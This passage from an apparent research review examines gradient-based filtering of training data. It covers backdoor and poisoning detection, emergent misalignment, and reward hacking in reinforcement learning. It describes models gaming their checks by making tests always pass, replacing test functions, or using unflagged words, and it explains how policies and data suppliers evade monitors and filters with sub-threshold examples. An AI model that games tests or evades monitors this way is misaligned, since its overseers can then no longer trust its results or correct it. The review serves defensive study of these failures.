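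A text judge also depends on someone knowing which harms to describe in its instructions. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026) argues that a language model reading a dataset has to guess what another model will learn from it, whereas the activations of the model being trained allow a direct measurement. In its experiments on preference data, predictions made before training explained about 90 percent of the variation in what models learned (R² = 0.9). One cluster of preference pairs rewarded fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, which few people would think to include in a judge's instructions.

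The researchers could not always fix a behavior after finding its cause. When they planted mentions of goblins in the training responses, the trained model mentioned goblins about half the time, and they could find and undo the effect. For two problems they had not planted, invented web links and flattery of people with nonsensical physics theories, their changes to the data and training worked only partially. Goodfire sells a tool based on this method, so a test by an outside group would be useful.

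This supports looking inside the model, but using activations also does that. The best evidence for gradients in particular comes from the maths problems with deliberate mistakes. Their text has nothing to do with the "evil" answers the model later gives, and the projections became unreliable. Even there, a judge told to check the arithmetic would probably have found the bad examples, and *Concept Influence* did not compare its methods with one.

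Judges may have more trouble with rollouts, because they have less to read when a model doesn't write out its reasoning. A hack that leaves no trace in the text still has a gradient and activations. In GRIFT's maths test, gradients detected such hacks better than activations did, until nearly all the responses were hacks.

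## Adaptation to the filter, and alternatives to dropping examples

A filter's measured error rates hold only if the data doesn't change in response to the filter. People who supply fine-tuning data may write examples that pass it. In reinforcement learning, the policy may shift toward hacks that the filter misses, because only those still earn a reward. This shift can happen even if nobody intends it and the model has no information about the filter.

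### Data written to pass the filter

A party that trains the model can manipulate influence scores (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2024, *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*), and so can people who supply the data (Wang and Deng, 2024, *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*).

Even if nobody tampers with the scores, a threshold can let through a large total effect, because it applies to each example separately while training adds up their effects. Suppose a filter removes every example with an inner product above 0.10, and the dataset contains 100 openly harmful examples that score 0.50 each and 1,000 milder ones that score 0.09 each. Measured by these scores, the removed examples have a combined effect of 100 × 0.50 = 50, and the milder ones that remain have a combined effect of 1,000 × 0.09 = 90.

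The scores of ordinary examples mostly cancel out. If 10,000 of them have independent scores around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05, their total is typically about 5 in either direction. The figure of 90 is too high if the milder examples all teach the same thing, since their gradients shrink as the model learns it. Their actual total could still be far larger than that of the ordinary examples.

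Developers could defend against this by also setting a limit on the average score of each source. By the same arithmetic, the average score of 100 ordinary examples would have a standard deviation of only 0.005, so a contributor whose 100 examples average 0.09 would stand out even though none of them crosses the threshold. Real sources differ in subject and format, so their averages vary more than this, and developers would have to calibrate the limit on sources they trust.

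Small pushes may also add up by accident, as the milder traces of a habit apparently did in Google DeepMind's filtering experiments.

### Why backdoor filters don't carry over

Some gradient filters already target deliberate poisoning, and their reported results are close to perfect. They look for backdoors that pair a trigger in the prompt with an output the attacker chose. In *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) compute each example's gradient for the model's output layer before fine-tuning. They compress the gradients, split them into two clusters and discard the smaller one.

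Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, avoid clustering by giving each example its own score. They break the output-layer gradient into independent patterns and measure the strength σⱼ of each (its singular value). With pⱼ as each pattern's share of the total strength, the score is

H = −(1/log k) Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ,

where k is the number of patterns, 16 by default. The score is 1 if all patterns are equally strong and close to 0 if one dominates. With two patterns, strengths of 9 and 1 give 0.47, and strengths of 5 and 5 give 1. Poisoned examples tend to have high scores.

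Zhao and colleagues tested this offline filter on Llama 2 7B with four question-answering datasets and four kinds of trigger, poisoning a tenth of the data. It caught every poisoned example in all 16 combinations and reduced the attack success rate (here, the share of triggered prompts that produced the attacker's output) to zero. It was less precise on WebQA, where F1 scores of 70 to 73 percent imply that more than 40 percent of the removed examples were clean.

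In both studies, however, every poisoned answer ended with the same invitation to click a malicious link. Wu and colleagues describe a backdoor as a "many-to-one mapping", and that is probably why the gradients are so easy to separate. One of the four triggers in the later study was a biblical writing style with no fixed word. The filter caught those examples just as reliably, so the fixed output seems to matter more than a fixed trigger.

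Data that causes emergent misalignment has no such shared output. Each insecure program answers a different request and has its own flaw, perhaps a single wrong argument, so there is no obvious reason for its output-layer gradient to have an unusual spread of patterns. Reddy and colleagues got AUCs of only 0.604 and 0.865 when they used gradient similarity to distinguish insecure code from closely matched secure code, even with the later misbehaviour as the reference.

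The assumption that the smaller cluster is the bad one also fails. The insecure-code dataset consists entirely of bad examples, and the mixtures in *Concept Influence* are half bad, so discarding the smaller cluster could remove the good half. The harm also varies in degree, unlike with backdoor examples, which either carry the attacker's output or don't. Paulo and colleagues found that some bad advice causes more misalignment than other bad advice.

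The two problems can still look alike after training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models that are misaligned only in certain contexts, much like a backdoor learned incidentally. Common remedies for emergent misalignment can leave misalignment that appears only in such contexts. A developer who filters the data, retrains and sees good answers on a standard test might therefore have removed only the misalignment that the test can detect.

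### A policy keeps the hacks that pay

Suppose a model attempts a programming task eight times. Three attempts use a hack that the filter flags, one uses a hack that it misses, and four fail. All four hacking attempts get a reward of 1. The table shows the GRPO advantages if the developers do nothing, drop the flagged attempts and recompute, or set the flagged rewards to 0.

| Treatment of flagged hacks | Each flagged hack | Missed hack | Each failure |
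|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Drop | | +2 | −0.50 |
| Penalise | −0.38 | +2.65 | −0.38 |

Both interventions stop training from reinforcing the flagged hack, but they also make the missed hack count at least twice as much. If honest attempts rarely succeed, the missed hack can become the dominant behavior.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* tested this with Qwen3 8B in the Countdown-Code game, where the model writes both an arithmetic expression and the code that checks it. The model could cheat by making the check always pass, by removing the rule that each number must be used once, or by substituting an easier problem. The monitor caught every case of the first hack and none of the others.

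Without any intervention, the model made the check always pass in most attempts. With a penalty for flagged attempts, it stopped doing this but removed the rule about the numbers in about 26 percent of attempts, whatever the size of the penalty. A developer relying only on this monitor would have seen no hacks.

The paper then compared penalties with filtering in six toy environments, using a model with 135 million parameters. In one environment, the model answers questions such as "What color is a banana?" and earns a bonus for the words "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed". The monitor flags the first three but not "indeed". With the penalty, the model learned to write "indeed" consistently. Across the six environments, both penalising and filtering greatly reduced the detectable hacks but left high rates of undetectable ones.

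These experiments show that a blind spot can defeat a filter, but not how often it will. The researchers deliberately chose environments where penalties fail, and their monitors follow simple rules. Results in Countdown-Code were much better when every hack was known. Khalifa and colleagues removed all hacks from the fine-tuning data before reinforcement learning, and hacking then stayed near zero throughout the run. Penalties based on whether each attempt was truly a hack kept hacking below 20 percent while the model's real performance kept improving.

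### Dropping compared with penalising

A 2025 benchmark compared the two interventions by training Qwen3 4B on LeetCode programming problems with a loophole that let the model replace the function that tests its code. Without an intervention, the trained model hacked about 79 percent of the time. The monitors that checked rollouts during training were the true labels, true labels with random errors, a probe on the model's activations, and a language model as judge.

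With the true labels, the penalty reduced hacking to about zero. Dropping the hacks left the rate at 0.9 percent and rising slowly, even though no hack contributed to an update. This is probably because the labels did not count it as hacking when the model replaced the test function but also solved the problem. Those rollouts stayed in training and probably reinforced replacing the test function.

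With imperfect monitors, dropping flagged rollouts was less reliable than penalising them. Hacking rose above 20 percent in four runs that dropped flagged rollouts and in one that penalised them. The policy learned to hack in two of the three runs that dropped rollouts flagged by the judge. This makes sense because dropping a hack doesn't penalise the policy, while any hack the monitor misses is still rewarded. However, penalties harmed coding ability more than dropping did when the monitor often flagged honest work.

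Dropping too many rollouts made hacking worse. In one run, the probe flagged more than half of the rollouts, so the few hacks it missed made up most of the remaining high-reward rollouts. Hacking then spread within a few steps.

Penalties can also be too small. In this environment, a failed attempt earned 0.5 for correct formatting, and a successful one earned 3.5. If the monitor catches 90 percent of hacks and a penalty of 3 reduces their reward to 0.5, the average hack earns 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8, still more than an honest failure. The penalty would have to exceed 3.33 to bring the average below 0.5.

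In the runs where hacking took over, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 points between the start and end of training. In one of them, responses grew unusually long, and the judge was less accurate on long responses. Hacking took over in too few runs to be sure that the model had adapted to the monitor. Wong and colleagues later studied the same kind of loophole and found that models can learn to evade even highly accurate probes and judges. Monitors that revealed more to the model through training suppressed hacking better, but models evaded them more often. Adding easier problems sometimes reduced hacking, perhaps because an honest solution is then more likely to earn the reward.

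### What would carry over to a gradient score

None of these monitors used gradient similarity, so applying the results to a gradient filter is an inference. The arithmetic of the eight attempts should still apply, because it depends only on which rollouts the filter flags. A reference built from hacks that rewrite the check might not match a hack that removes a rule, and the missed hack would then gain weight in the same way. The problems with related behaviours and with dropping too much of a batch should also apply.

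A cosine score might also miss hacks in longer responses, because ordinary tokens dilute the hack's effect on the gradient. A policy that happened to write more text around its hacks would get lower scores and keep more of its rewards.

Other forms of evasion should be harder. A misleading comment can lead a judge to label a hack as honest code, but it changes a gradient score only if it changes the gradient. If a rollout's gradient is orthogonal to the reference, a small plain gradient step on it doesn't make the reference hacks more likely, whatever the text contains. This doesn't protect against hacks missing from the reference, and many rollouts just below the threshold can together still make the reference hacks more likely.

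Unlike a text judge, a gradient score can start to miss a hack as the hack becomes common. The hack's gradient usually shrinks, so its inner product with the reference can fall below a fixed threshold even if the text stays the same and the developers keep refreshing the reference.

### Removing only the conflicting part of an update

Instead of dropping examples, a developer can keep all of them and change the update. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, do this for fine-tuning data supplied by users. At every step, their method computes one gradient on a batch of user data, g_user, and another on trusted safety data, g_align. If the inner product of the two is negative, a step on the user data would raise the safety loss. The method then removes the part of g_user that points against g_align:

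g′_user = g_user − (g_user · g_align / ‖g_align‖²) · g_align.

If the inner product isn't negative, g_user stays as it is. The final update uses g′_user + ρ · g_align, where ρ sets the weight of the safety data and is normally 1.

If g_user = (3, −1) and g_align = (0, 2), their inner product is −2, so the method subtracts (−2/4) · (0, 2) = (0, −1), which leaves (3, 0). The user's data can still change the first parameter but no longer moves the second in a direction that reduces safety. Adding g_align to this result gives (3, 2).

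The safety loss measures how far the model's word probabilities on harmful requests have moved from those of the original model. This gives much more information than a fixed refusal. With only ten safety examples, the model trained with this loss gave unsafe answers 4.6 percent of the time, compared with 31.5 percent when it learned to imitate written refusals.

In the main test, Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B on a mixture of 1,000 harmful answers and sentiment classification examples. They used 100 safety examples. The table gives the percentage of answers to harmful requests that a safety classifier flagged as unsafe.

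| Harmful share of user data | Ordinary fine-tuning | SafeInstr | SafeGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34.9 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 51.0 | 16.7 | 3.9 |
| 15% | 53.0 | 24.2 | 4.3 |
| 20% | 54.1 | 32.7 | 4.4 |
| 25% | 53.8 | 37.5 | 4.2 |

SafeInstr, which mixes safety examples into the user's data, worked slightly better than SafeGrad when 5 percent of the data was harmful. As that share grew, SafeInstr became much less effective, while SafeGrad's results barely changed. SafeGrad's average accuracy on the sentiment task was 93.7 percent, compared with 94.3 percent for ordinary fine-tuning.

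It isn't clear how much of this comes from the projection. The cosine between the two gradients was 0.02 with no harmful data, −0.05 with 25 percent and −0.16 with only harmful data. At −0.05, the projection turns the user gradient by about 3 degrees and leaves its length almost unchanged. Much of the effect may therefore come from the safety gradient, which is added at every step. A run with that gradient but without the projection would show how much each contributes.

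The projection addresses small pushes that add up, because it corrects conflicts of any size. But it works on the average gradient of a batch, so a harmful example can escape correction if the rest of the batch outweighs it. AdamW then rescales the combined gradient, so the actual step may not be exactly at right angles to the safety gradient.

SafeGrad loses any useful learning that conflicts with the safety data, although it reduced accuracy only slightly in these tests. It also needs nearly four times the compute of ordinary fine-tuning (GPU memory multiplied by time), or about twice with written refusals. It protects only what the safety data covers, so if training on insecure code doesn't conflict with refusing harmful requests, SafeGrad would leave that update unchanged.

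### Staying within directions learned from clean data

SafeGrad removes one direction and allows the rest. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* does the reverse, by allowing a few trusted directions and blocking everything else. For each weight matrix, the method works as follows:

1. Train the model for a small number of steps on clean data and record how the weights change.
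2. Break this change into independent patterns and keep the K strongest, with strengths σ₁ to σ_K. Each pattern has an output direction, which describes how it changes the layer's output.
3. Give each direction the weight αᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + … + σ_K).
4. During reinforcement learning, replace every gradient G with U Λ Uᵀ G, where the columns of U are the trusted output directions and Λ contains their weights.

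Suppose a layer has three outputs and the clean steps changed mainly the first two, with strengths of 3 and 1. The weights are then 0.75, 0.25 and 0. A gradient column of (4, 4, 4) becomes (3, 1, 0), so training can no longer change the third output. The method doesn't restrict which inputs trigger a change.

The researchers tested this on the BigMath problems with a hidden answer, using a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The table gives the average true reward, measured without the loophole.

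| Training | Peak | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.000 |
| 1 trusted direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| 5 trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| 10 trusted directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Under ordinary training, the model exploited the loophole and reached a flawed reward of nearly 0.9 within about 50 steps. With one trusted direction, it had not reached that level after 400 steps. With five or ten, it did not hack until about step 200. If the stated batch size counts individual responses, two passes take about 190 steps, so the last column stops just before the model starts hacking with five or ten directions.

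The paper describes the effect as a delay. Some of the delay may come from slower learning in general, since the projection discards most of each gradient and shrinks what is left. A comparison with projection onto random directions would help test this. Slower learning can't be the whole explanation, though, because the peak true reward was slightly higher than in ordinary training.

This method discards any learning that the clean steps did not cover. Using a single direction keeps the model from learning the hack for longest, but it also limits how much the model can learn overall. Adding directions lets the model learn more of both the task and the hack. The clean data must also resemble the task, and directions fixed at the start can become outdated. The researchers mention early positive results from updating the directions during training.

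### Routing flagged updates into parameters that are later deleted

Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning (GRAFT), the method that *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* proposes, lets the model learn the hack but tries to control where it is stored. It freezes the original model and adds two sets of neurons to each layer, one to keep and one to delete. (The researchers also tried LoRA, but it separated the behaviours less well.) Training then repeats these steps:

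1. The model generates rollouts with both sets switched on, and a monitor flags suspected hacks.
2. Unflagged rollouts update both sets.
3. Flagged rollouts update only the set that will be deleted, with twice the usual weight.
4. In a separate environment without loopholes, the model practises with only the kept set switched on, and only that set is updated.

After training, the developers remove the second set. The monitor never changes the reward, so a flagged hack gets the same reward as an unflagged one, and the reward doesn't push the policy from flagged hacks toward unflagged ones.

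GRAFT also changes how GRPO calculates advantages. It subtracts the mean reward of the unflagged rollouts but divides by the standard deviation of the whole group. Suppose a flagged hack and an honest success each get a reward of 1 and two failures get 0. The honest success then has an advantage of +1.33 and each failure has −0.67. These three advantages sum to zero, so the rollouts that update the kept neurons don't push probabilities down overall.

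In Countdown-Code, the full model made the check always pass in up to 38 percent of attempts. After deletion, the rate for all kinds of hacks was 1.6 percent, below the 4.7 percent measured before reinforcement learning. The model also solved more problems without hacking than it did before training, by about 16 points in the paper's text and 19 in an appendix table. When the researchers trained both sets on every rollout and then deleted one, the model still hacked about 22 percent of the time, so the low rate depends on the routing.

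A supervised version worked with far fewer labels. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 32B on coding transcripts, half of which contained hacks, and labelled only a fifth of the hacks. They then gave the model 99 new tasks with a prompt that told it to cheat, and it cheated on none of them. A model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30 percent. Without that prompt, the results were less clear because most methods had hack rates below about 5 percent. Dropping only the labelled hacks was one of the exceptions. Each method had a single training run.

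The paper offers three possible reasons why GRAFT also suppresses hacks that the monitor misses:

- **Less exploration.** A policy that already earns the full reward from the detectable hack gains little by finding another.
- **Smaller updates.** If the deletable neurons already make undetected hacks likely, those hacks produce smaller gradients.
- **Absorption.** An undetected hack may mostly strengthen features that the deletable neurons already contain.

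The first explanation fits the Countdown-Code result, where the undetectable hacks never spread. It can't explain the supervised result, because the training data there was fixed. The researchers consider their evidence for absorption weak.

All three depend on the detected hacks having something in common with the missed ones. In a toy environment with addition problems, swapping the detectable and undetectable words made GRAFT fail, and the final model hacked about 60 percent of the time.

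GRAFT can also delete useful skills, because honest rollouts update both sets of neurons. If the policy learns to hack every time, it produces no honest solutions to learn from. Skipping the practice in step 4 reduced performance to nearly zero in two toy environments, but made no significant difference in Countdown-Code. Developers must also be willing to train a model that openly hacks until the final deletion, which is a bigger concern for an agent with access to real systems than for one that solves arithmetic puzzles.

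A gradient-similarity score could serve as GRAFT's monitor, though the paper did not test this. An honest rollout that the score wrongly flagged would still not train the kept neurons, much as if a filter had dropped it. But a hack just below the threshold would no longer receive more reward than one just above it, so training would push the policy less toward hacks just below the threshold.
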